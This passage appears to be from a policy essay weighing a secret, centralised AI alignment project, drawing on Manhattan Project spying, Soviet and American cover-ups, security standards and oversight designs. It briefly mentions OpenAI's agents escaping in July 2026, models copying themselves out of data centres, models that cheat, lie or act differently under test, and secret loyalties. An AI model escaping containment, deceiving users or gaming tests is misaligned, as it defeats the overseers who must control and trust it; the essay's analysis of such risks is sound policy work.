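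Historians can only estimate how much time the spies saved. Holloway puts it at one to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists cites two. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives Holloway's estimate more loosely, as months or even years. All these figures depend on guessing when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without help, and American experts at the time were bad at that. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, some physicists in 1946 expected a Soviet bomb in about five years. In 1948 Arthur Compton, who had run the project's Chicago laboratory, thought it would take until at least 1952 and wouldn't have been surprised by 1970. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

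The first Soviet atomic test came 49 months after the American one. If spying saved the Soviets 12 to 24 months, the American lead would have been 61 to 73 months without it, so spying shortened the lead by between a fifth and a third. The remaining lead came mainly from the need for uranium and plants, which spies could not supply.

AI companies have much less time to lose. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A leak that saved a rival one year would wipe out that lead. Stolen weights would be worse than a stolen bomb design, since the thief would need only chips and electricity to use them.

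Secrecy did work against Germany, the enemy the Manhattan Project's founders feared most. The news of Hiroshima astonished captured German physicists. The Soviet Union learned more because some of the project's scientists sympathised with it and because it started spying early. According to Smithsonian Magazine, an informant in the British civil service told Moscow about Britain's bomb research within days of the secret decision to begin it in 1941, and Soviet spies heard of the Manhattan Project before the FBI did.

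The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the spies may have wanted to stop one country from having a monopoly on the bomb. Staff on a secret project to give one government control of superintelligence could have the same motive, however carefully they were vetted.

The people running a project may also believe it is secure while it is leaking. Fuchs did not confess until 1950. Klehr and Haynes (2019) note in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* that until 1995 the public knew of only two Los Alamos spies, Fuchs and Greenglass. The FBI identified Seborer in 1955, after he had left for the Soviet Union, and his story stayed in classified files for more than sixty years.

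Isolation can still prevent accidental leaks. Researchers who rarely meet outsiders have fewer chances to say too much at a conference, and foreign agents have fewer chances to befriend them. But this protects mainly against carelessness, and the spies at Los Alamos passed on secrets deliberately.

### What the security levels demand

RAND has also produced the most widely used AI security scale. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels by the attackers each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale to cover ideas, and their additions show how the demands on staff grow.

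| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what protecting ideas requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | amateurs | little beyond ordinary good practice |
| 2 | professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | criminal gangs and disloyal employees | formal classification and monitoring of insiders |
| 4 | leading states' agencies in their routine operations | limits on foreign travel, reports on personal relationships, review of publications |
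| 5 | the most capable states in their top-priority operations | government-style vetting, no remote work, on-site living quarters |

AI companies were low on this scale in 2025. In May of that year, Thiergart (2025) guessed in *Security* that most leading laboratories were just completing level 2 and moving towards level 3. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company had reached level 3. Companies don't publish enough for outsiders to check either claim, and their security may well have improved since.

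Thiergart helps lead a task force that wants companies to have the option of level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The group's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would put research on a network with no outside connections and keep the weights in even more restricted areas, each inside a single building.

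The draft isolates the computers much more than the people. Its network may include offices in cities such as San Francisco if they meet the same physical standards as the data centres. The draft is meant to protect research secrets as well as weights, so Thiergart and colleagues evidently don't think top security requires a remote town. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, however, include on-site housing and travel restrictions at level 5. Nobody can say who is right until somebody operates at this level. But on-site housing is meant to protect ideas, so a project that planned to publish most of its ideas would have little need for it.

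Isolated computers can also keep the models in during alignment research. The draft treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the building as a kind of insider threat, but doesn't yet include measures specific to that danger. The escape of OpenAI's agents made this a practical concern. Thiergart thinks that no containment can hold a superintelligence indefinitely, but that good containment would delay its escape.

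### The price in research speed

As far as outsiders know, no AI company works at level 5, so nobody has measured how much working at that level slows research. The newest evidence is about how much time preparing for better security takes. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

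This is weak evidence about how much security alone slows work. Anthropic did not say how much of the delay was for security, or which security level it was aiming for. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

The continuing burden could be much larger. Under the draft standard, any work that needs direct access to the most sensitive weights must use code that the organisation has tested and approved. That includes fine-tuning a model and studying its internal workings, both central to alignment research. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a small experiment takes two hours and getting approval for its code takes six. A researcher who needs each result before designing the next experiment would then complete a quarter as many as before. A well-run project could approve whole families of experiments in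 advance, but alignment researchers often don't know what they will want to try next.

Compartmentalisation would add to the delay. At level 5, RAND's highest, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit this is particularly hard in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Thiergart, who wants level 5, says that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret American programmes would have prohibitive costs, and that frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert.

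Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and found them divided over whether the highest levels of security were worth it. In general, neither side denied that strong security was needed or that it had serious drawbacks, so they disagreed mainly about how valuable the secrets were. Slowing the project may be justified to protect weights that could let a rival automate AI research, but not to protect a method that the project hopes everyone will adopt.

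Competition discourages companies from accepting this burden, a problem a central project might not have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy, evidently Google DeepMind's, that recommends level 4 for models able to automate AI research but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. A company that adopted it alone would fall behind. Putting everyone in one project would solve this, but so would a law requiring the same security of every company.

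The best argument for involving a government is that companies may be unable to reach the highest levels of security by themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that stopping theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. Much of that help is vetting staff and sharing intelligence about attackers, which a government could do for several companies without taking over their research.

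### One site against many

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the case that a single project is easier to secure. It has fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect, and it can spend more on security than any one company.

Suppose each of four companies has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If the four models are about equally good, a thief needs only one of them, so a single project would be safer if its risk were below 34%.

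Isolation might keep the work secure, but Forethought expects a single project to attract more serious attacks, and to attract them before its defences are ready. A very large project could also have more people and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Forethought concludes that the overall effect on theft is unclear, but that centralising is more likely to keep model weights from minor thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive. This seems right, though Forethought presents it as a rough research note and offers no data.

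All of this assumes the project replaces the companies. A project that did only alignment research would leave the companies' model weights where they were and add one more place to steal from. It could avoid adding another by having its researchers study the models inside the companies' own data centres, as outside evaluators have begun to do at Anthropic.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a single site would also be dangerous because rivals could see it. They say satellites would easily spot the desert compound proposed for an American superintelligence project, and China would have reason to act before the project finished, whether it feared American dominance or an American accident. They also consider security against a superpower implausible. It could take years, and the government would have to remove the many Chinese researchers at American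 companies and move everyone else somewhere isolated, which they call ineffective and self-destructive. They would accept security good enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

Thiergart also rejects these measures, which is partly why she is more hopeful about resisting a superpower. She thinks the industry can't rely entirely on American citizens and needs a new way to vet foreigners. So people who disagree about whether top security is achievable still agree that an isolated town of cleared citizens is a poor way to pursue it.

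The argument about provocation is weaker against a project that only does alignment research, because a rival has little to fear from safer American models. But a satellite photograph of a large data centre can't show what research happens inside, so if the project were secret, a suspicious government would have to assume the worst. Forethought warns that China might respond to a single Western AGI project by speeding up its own. Publishing the research and admitting foreign inspectors would make that response less likely, but a secret project could do neither.

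### Sharing the weights among governments

Governments running a project together would each want assurance that none of the others could take the model and use it alone. MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, published by Forethought, would encrypt the weights and give each founding government a part. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other member countries. They would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use.

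MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a mathematical way to split a secret such as an encryption key. In a simple version, any two members can recover the key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member holds a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line, but one point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. If the project requires six members to recover the key, it replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine (a polynomial of degree five). With nine founding members, any five who conspired would learn nothing about the key, and if three members lost their parts, the other six could still recover it.

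Encryption protects stored weights very well, but researchers need a working model every day, and the computers that run it have to decrypt the weights. In principle, the chips could decrypt them internally without revealing them to anyone in the building. Thiergart and colleagues report that current commercial chips fall short of this, and that their makers don't claim to protect them against physical attack. For now, a government with a data centre on its territory could probably obtain the weights if it was willing to break the agreement.

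Spreading the data centres across countries also conflicts with the draft standard, which keeps each protected set of weights in one building and limits how much data can leave electronically. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether training a model across distant sites would be practical under this rule. The project might have to train in one country, whose government would then have the best chance to take the trained model.

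Kill switches would give the smaller members some power to respond, but they would also let any one leader stop the whole project, perhaps over an unrelated dispute. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this and suggests a milder version, in which each founding member owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own share.

Splitting the weights would not protect ideas, which researchers from nine countries could carry home. The project would also depend on each member country to judge whether its own people were reliable. Fuchs got into Los Alamos partly because the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was.

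## Who could tell whether a secret project was failing or doing harm?

The vetting and fences that keep rivals out of a project also keep out most of the people who could tell its sponsor that it is going badly. A company's customers can stop buying, and other scientists can try to repeat a university's results. The sponsor of a secret project learns about it mainly from reports, visits and demonstrations that the project arranges. If an employee thinks these are misleading, telling an outsider may be a crime.

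### What a sponsor can see

Bad news also gets lost on its way up to the sponsor. If it has to pass through four managers, and each passes it on 80% of the time, the sponsor hears about 41% of it (0.8⁴). These numbers are invented, but the real loss can be large. In the Soviet bioweapons programme, frightened staff falsified results.

The Manhattan Project kept even senior politicians from checking its work. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war contracts, asked about the enormous plant at Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him it was part of an important secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. He got his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, after he became president.

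In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that the Manhattan Project had cost nearly $2 billion and might still fail. He suggested a review by outside scientists. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Roosevelt that the project already employed many eminent physicists, including four Nobel Prize winners, and no such review took place. The bomb worked, so a review might only have wasted time. But the people best able to judge the project were already working for it, and an alignment project that hired most of the field would leave its sponsor in the same position.

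### Kyshtym, 1957

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium plant beside the closed city of Chelyabinsk-40 in the Urals. Soviet maps didn't show the city, so people later named the accident after Kyshtym, a nearby town. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) reports that the tank's cooling system had failed without anyone noticing. About 90% of the radioactive material fell within 5 km of the tank, and wind carried the rest over a strip about 300 km long (Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957*, 2007).

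The plant's managers and their ministry knew what had happened but did not tell the villagers. Officials ordered peasants to slaughter their livestock and bury their crops without saying why, and the local press speculated that strange colours in the sky were polar lights. The authorities took 22 months to move about 10,700 people. At first, people took in radioactive material mainly from bread made with contaminated grain.

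Rabl writes that by 1960 the CIA also had a clear picture from informants and aerial photographs, but kept quiet to protect the nuclear industry's image and avoid questions about safety at Hanford. A sponsor therefore can't count on a rival government to expose a secret project's failures, even when the rival knows about them.

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, brought the accident to Western attention in 1976, but people in the Western nuclear industry dismissed his account. He then supported it with clues from ecology papers that Soviet scientists had published openly, a method *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) discusses. Researchers connected with the Oak Ridge laboratory reviewed more than 150 Soviet articles and reached the same conclusion. The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* reports that these researchers also asked Soviet scientists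 to share what they had learned from a cleanup on a scale nobody else had attempted.

The Soviet government first admitted the 1957 accident in June 1989. Its official explanation, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, was that it had kept quiet because the plant was military. The admission was incomplete. The state news agency put the release at 2 million curies, which matches only the tenth that the wind carried away. It also described the evacuation as urgent, though the evacuation had taken nearly two years.

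### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a large industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. The spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the secret Soviet bioweapons programme. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it, and the machines then ran for several hours. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths. The true toll is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

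Officials blamed contaminated meat, and leaflets warned residents about meat from unofficial markets. Military commanders and the KGB knew this was false, but local doctors had to treat patients without being told the real source. Soviet officials gave the same explanation to American scientists in 1988, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and prominent opponent of biological weapons, found it plausible.

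Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they used these to show that victims had breathed in the spores. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak. Meselson led a team to the city and in 1994 published a map showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. The samples were still usable decades later, when *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* reported the bacterium's genome.

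Outsiders could reconstruct both accidents because radiation and anthrax leave physical traces, but a mistaken alignment method might leave none. If researchers on a closed project wrongly concluded that a method worked, outsiders would have little to examine until a model trained with it did something harmful.

### The American radiation experiments

Democracies have hidden harm as well. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors working with the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how much of it the body retains so they could set safe limits for workers. Few if any of the patients knew what the injections contained. In April 1947 a commission official wrote that the agency should classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", a use of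 secrecy that protects the agency rather than national security.

Congressional staff described the injections in a 1986 report, which got little attention. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, named several of the patients and told their stories. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, then began opening the files, and in January 1994 President Clinton set up an advisory committee.

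The committee reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive material that were unlikely to cause physical harm, and doctors published many of the results in medical journals. The committee recommended apologies and compensation for people from whom officials had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. In a 1953 memo, the defence secretary had required consent for certain military experiments, but the memo was top secret until 1975, so many of the researchers it was meant to bind probably never saw it.

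### Inspectors and committees with clearance

All three stories took more than a decade to come out fully. An alignment project with only a few years to work would need oversight that functions while the work is still secret.

A government can clear inspectors to examine a secret project. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, an official with legal power to demand the agency's records, finished a review of its secret detention and interrogation programme and found that interrogators had used unauthorised methods. But for years the CIA told only a few members of Congress about the programme. It first told most of the Senate intelligence committee in September 2006, on the day President Bush announced the programme publicly.

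The committee's staff later went through millions of pages of CIA records. In a summary published in 2014, they concluded that the agency had repeatedly given officials inaccurate information about how well the methods worked, a finding the CIA partly disputed. During the study, CIA employees searched computers that the staff were using, and the agency's director later apologised. So overseers with clearance can uncover serious problems, but they need the original records rather than briefings, and they may get them too late.

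Overseers can also become too supportive of what they oversee. From 1946 Congress had a joint committee on atomic energy, and the law required officials to keep it fully informed. Its members became knowledgeable, but also leading promoters of nuclear power. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after years of complaints that it was too close to the industry.

### Dissenters, outside reviewers and end dates

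In 2002, three former employees of the National Security Agency and a former congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about Trailblazer, a secret project to sift digital communications. They said the agency had rejected a cheaper system that worked better. The inspector general largely agreed with them in a December 2004 report, and the agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after reportedly spending more than $1 billion.

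In 2007 the FBI raided the complainants' homes while looking for the source of a newspaper leak about a different programme. Thomas Drake, an agency executive, had helped the inspectors and had also talked to a reporter. Prosecutors later charged him under the Espionage Act, but dropped those charges in 2011 when he pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence. The official channel had produced an accurate report, but the raids and prosecution would have made others at the agency hesitate to use it.

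Outside reviewers risk less because their careers don't depend on the project. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances, has advised the American government on secret work since 1960. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how plutonium ages and agreed that the cores of most American bombs would last at least 100 years, about twice as long as officials had assumed. This finding weakened the case for a large new factory to make replacement cores. But a sponsor can dismiss such a group. The Pentagon's research agency stopped funding JASON in 2002 after the group refused to accept members the agency had chosen, and JASON had to find another sponsor.

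The choice of reviewers matters just as much. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess its secret evidence on the Soviet Union. Most of them already believed that the agency underestimated the Soviets. They found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines but suggested that one might exist anyway, and several of their estimates proved far too high. A panel of alignment researchers from one school of thought could similarly overestimate or underestimate a project's problems.

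A fixed end date forces the sponsor to decide whether to continue, which makes failure harder to ignore, but only if the people deciding know what they are voting on. The law that the American government used to collect phone records in bulk had expiry dates, and Congress renewed it several times. Many members did not know about the collection, although some of them could have read a classified description. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, Congress let the law lapse briefly in 2015 and ended bulk collection.

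Another option is to reduce the secrecy that overseers have to deal with. In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation, in which officials control what citizens may know through rules that citizens can't see. It found that officials classified far too much, which made people take real secrets less seriously. Moynihan argued that the Army had kept even President Truman from learning that it could read Soviet spies' messages, though historians disagree about what Truman knew.

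The commission unanimously proposed a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. Most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency justified keeping them longer. Congress never passed the law. An alignment project could still adopt the principle by publishing its findings unless somebody gave written reasons not to, but its secrets would need to expire much sooner than ten years.

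### What Hastings-Woodhouse proposes

Hastings-Woodhouse has the most detailed plan for overseeing a secret AI project from inside. She takes no position on whether the American government should centralise work on AGI, but proposes seven safety features in case it does. Four concern oversight:

- Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff who objected to a decision could take the matter to a panel outside their own chain of command. A representative would speak for them so that they could stay anonymous, and they could appeal.
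- Anyone on the technical staff could stop a training run by telling one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.
- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would decide whether the project could train a larger model or use one internally. The team would have to show that the next step was safe.
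- An inspector general with technical expertise would check whether safety measures worked. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because people who also have to weigh the benefits of continuing may shade their estimates.

The other features are a division for intelligence and diplomatic crises, a programme to develop ways to verify international agreements, and limits on how far AI systems may automate the research.

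The plan improves on earlier practice most by giving its board binding power. Hastings-Woodhouse models the board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts inspect American weapons plants. The Department of Energy has to answer that board's recommendations but can reject them. In 2018 the department issued an order limiting that board's access to staff and sites, and Congress had to pass a law the following year to strengthen its rights.

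The whistleblower protections would also need a change in the law. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to show when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests considering a lower standard, a reasonable belief that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan is better at detecting danger than at detecting a lack of progress. It asks the project to keep assessing whether it is on course to solve alignment, and to have separate teams pursue different approaches. But the plan relies on measures of progress that nobody has yet developed. She admits that full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's are not yet possible, and concludes that following her rules would probably mean pausing.

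Finding qualified overseers would be difficult too. She suggests recruiting the board from independent groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but a central alignment project would most want to hire the same people. A sponsor could avoid Stimson's problem by paying some of them to stay outside the project permanently and giving them access to its records. Anonymity might also fail in a small team, where colleagues could guess who had raised a technical objection.

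### Concentration of power

Hastings-Woodhouse says the danger of concentrated power deserves serious attention, but she leaves it out of her plan. Forethought considers it the main reason to oppose a single Western AGI project. Such a project would control far more resources than any one company and work more closely with the government. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Its leaders might find it easier to train models with secret loyalties, which would serve particular people while appearing to serve everyone.

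Forethought accepts that the project could have checks and balances, but points out that leaders could reverse these more easily than they could remove competitors. The project would follow its own rules only as long as someone enforced them, because unlike a company, it wouldn't have to respond to rivals to survive. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good.

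A project limited to alignment research would be less dangerous, because it wouldn't necessarily own the most capable models, but secrecy would still matter. A method that makes AI reliably obey its operators would also make it obey a would-be dictator. Publishing the method would let outsiders use it and check whose instructions the models followed, which they couldn't do if only one government had it.

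### How open are today's companies?

AI companies also decide most of what outsiders see. They test models internally before releasing them, and their staff sign confidentiality agreements. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after the press reported them.

The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 show how hard it can be to judge a dispute from outside. The company parted ways with three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*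 (2026), an Associated Press story.

Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate its agents' escape that July. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. OpenAI replied that its investigation had found clear policy violations and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

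Still, the public heard both sides within days. METR had also published a detailed report on the escape in late August, about a month after OpenAI disclosed it. In a classified project, the researchers could not have safely described their work to reporters, and an outside evaluator might have been unable to publish.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

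A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. If six companies each hired an auditor, outsiders could at least compare the audits, and an auditor who missed a danger at one company might look careless if another auditor found it elsewhere. A single secret project would allow no such comparison, so its sponsor would have to choose the auditor independently of the project and give it the right to report to people the project did not control.

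## Is alignment a problem that such a project can solve?

A central project could have able staff, tight security and honest auditors and still fail, because money and concentrated effort can't solve every problem. They did produce the atomic bomb, but whether they could also solve alignment depends on how much the two problems have in common.

### Four differences from the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where the cases differ, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. But the reviewed works are about how governments should control a dangerous technology. Whether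 researchers can solve a technical problem on demand depends instead on whether they have an agreed theory, a decisive test, work that they can divide, and access to what they are studying.

A commenter on *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, an online essay from 2022, argues that the time needed to build the uranium bomb depended on two unknown numbers, the amount of enriched uranium it required and the rate at which plants could produce it. If a bomb needed 50 kg and the plants made 5 kg a month, the first bomb would take ten months. Early estimates of the amount varied about tenfold, so the commenter puts the possible wait at one to ten years, but physicists had a theory of the bomb and knew what to measure to narrow that range. This account has the benefit of hindsight and leaves out the trouble with plutonium. Still, nobody can make a comparable estimate for alignment, because researchers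 don't agree on which quantities to measure.

It is also easy to tell whether a bomb works, whereas a model's good behaviour in tests is much weaker evidence that it is aligned. If a model passes all of *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those in the trials, and only if the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. The decisive trial would be to give a superhuman system real power, and a failure then might be impossible to reverse.

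Once the leaders of the Manhattan Project knew what they needed, they could assign explosives to one group, metallurgy to another and the plants to contractors. Some alignment work is just as easy to divide, such as writing test scenarios or running the same experiment on many models. But nobody has a complete list of the parts a solution would need, so a director could assign every known task and still miss one that the solution needs.

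Alignment researchers and the Los Alamos physicists are more evenly matched in their access to what they study. Alignment researchers can copy a model, alter it, rerun an experiment exactly and inspect every weight, which makes many of their experiments far cheaper than a physicist's. But they can't study the superhuman systems they are most worried about, because those don't exist yet. Los Alamos also had to wait for its first reactor-made plutonium, but it could then measure the material safely because a small amount can't explode. Alignment researchers may not have a similarly safe way to study a superhuman system.

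### Missing foundations or ordinary engineering

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that alignment research is too new, and the problem too difficult, for a crash programme. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until somebody has solved the main problems. Their evidence is that developers have failed to solve much easier problems. Users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users.

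*Manhattan project for aligned AI* considers a project with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. It argues that even very large sums would not have been enough in the conditions of 2022, because the scientists had no common understanding of the problem and no plan to follow. Even 40 highly motivated top scientists, it argues, probably could not solve alignment in a few years. The essay recommends first making the danger clearer and narrowing down the possible approaches, so that a later project would have something to scale up.

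The opposing view is that alignment is now a branch of engineering, and that researchers learn by trying methods on real models. Deep learning advanced mostly through experiments rather than theory. Leike reported that Anthropic had reduced one kind of harmful behaviour almost to zero, which is the sort of progress we would expect if this view is right. Better models can also be more useful to study. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, gives an example from image recognition. People can't make much sense of the features inside a small network trained on handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those in a larger network trained on photographs.

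A field can make a lot of progress without theoretical foundations. Engineers built useful steam engines long before physicists understood heat, and they learned from boiler explosions. Alignment researchers can also learn from failures, as long as the failures are small, like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether methods that work on today's models will keep working on much more capable ones. Scher and colleagues admit that they give only general intuitions about why alignment is hard, not a full defence. Problems that persist in current models may also be easy ones that developers leave unsolved because customers tolerate them. The engineering side has real results, but only from models that people can still check. Present evidence justifies confidence in engineering for the next model or two, but not in any approach to aligning superintelligence.

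### Work that people have to do in order

In his essay, Soares calls research parallel if many people can do parts of it at once, and serial if each step has to wait for the one before. He considers studying the behaviour of existing models mostly parallel, since many researchers could share the work of making observations. He considers building a theory of how minds and goals work mostly serial, because people often have to absorb one set of concepts before anyone can invent a better one.

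He illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. The chains can run at the same time, so the whole job takes 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A discovery that completed all 900 parallel person-years but brought AGI two years closer would leave the job unfinished.

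The same logic limits what a large budget can buy. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, and a project does everything else *k* times as fast, then

new time ÷ old time = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*

If 60% of the work has to be done in sequence and the rest goes ten times as fast, the job takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time. A ten-year job would take 6.4 years, only 1.56 times as fast. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. The table shows the overall speed-up for other values.

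| Share of work in sequence | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5.00 |
| 40% | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Nobody knows how much of alignment research is serial. One commenter on *A note about differential technological development* objects that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering can speed up enormously, as it does in wartime. The reply is that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that a huge number of engineers could help once somebody works out how to do it in principle. The same commenter adds that people may not know which serial problems are worth 25 years of work until they have done parallel research. This seems right, and it gives even someone who accepts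 Soares's model a good reason to fund many exploratory projects.

Central direction could help with part of this. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by the scarcer of two things, the effort available and the ability to divide that effort, coordinate it and combine the results. A good director might find ways to split work that looked indivisible. But Soares has also observed that strong new alignment researchers tend to pursue their own directions without speeding up anyone else's, and putting them on one site would not by itself change that.

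Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument against leaving safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. Ord looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, so the leader would have very little time for safety. A crash project that started that late could do a lot of work in parallel but hardly any that has to be done in sequence.

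A project that is both large and isolated therefore doesn't fit either view of alignment very well. If the field mostly lacks foundations, a small group of theorists might benefit from being left alone for years, but they would have little use for thousands of colleagues. If alignment is mostly engineering, a large staff and budget would help a great deal, but isolating the engineers from the rest of the field would waste some of that benefit.

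### The nearest real trials

No government has run an isolated alignment project, but four efforts have tried parts of the idea.

| Effort | Resources | Rules | Known output | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI's closed research, from 2017 | about $7.4 million in 2020 for the whole institute | secret unless staff decided otherwise | almost nothing public from its main line | leaders gave up on it in 2020 |
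| OpenAI's Superalignment team, from 2023 | a promised fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured | one team in a company, free to publish | several papers and $10 million in outside grants | broke up in May 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence, from 2024 | about $3 billion by April 2025 | closed company with no products | nothing public by the end of 2025 | none announced |
| Alignment Project, from 2025 | more than £27 million | grants to many outside groups | too early to judge | still running |

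### MIRI's closed research

MIRI's experiment is the most informative of the four about secrecy, because the institute explained its reasons in advance and judged the results afterwards. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced in November that the institute would keep most of its results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research.

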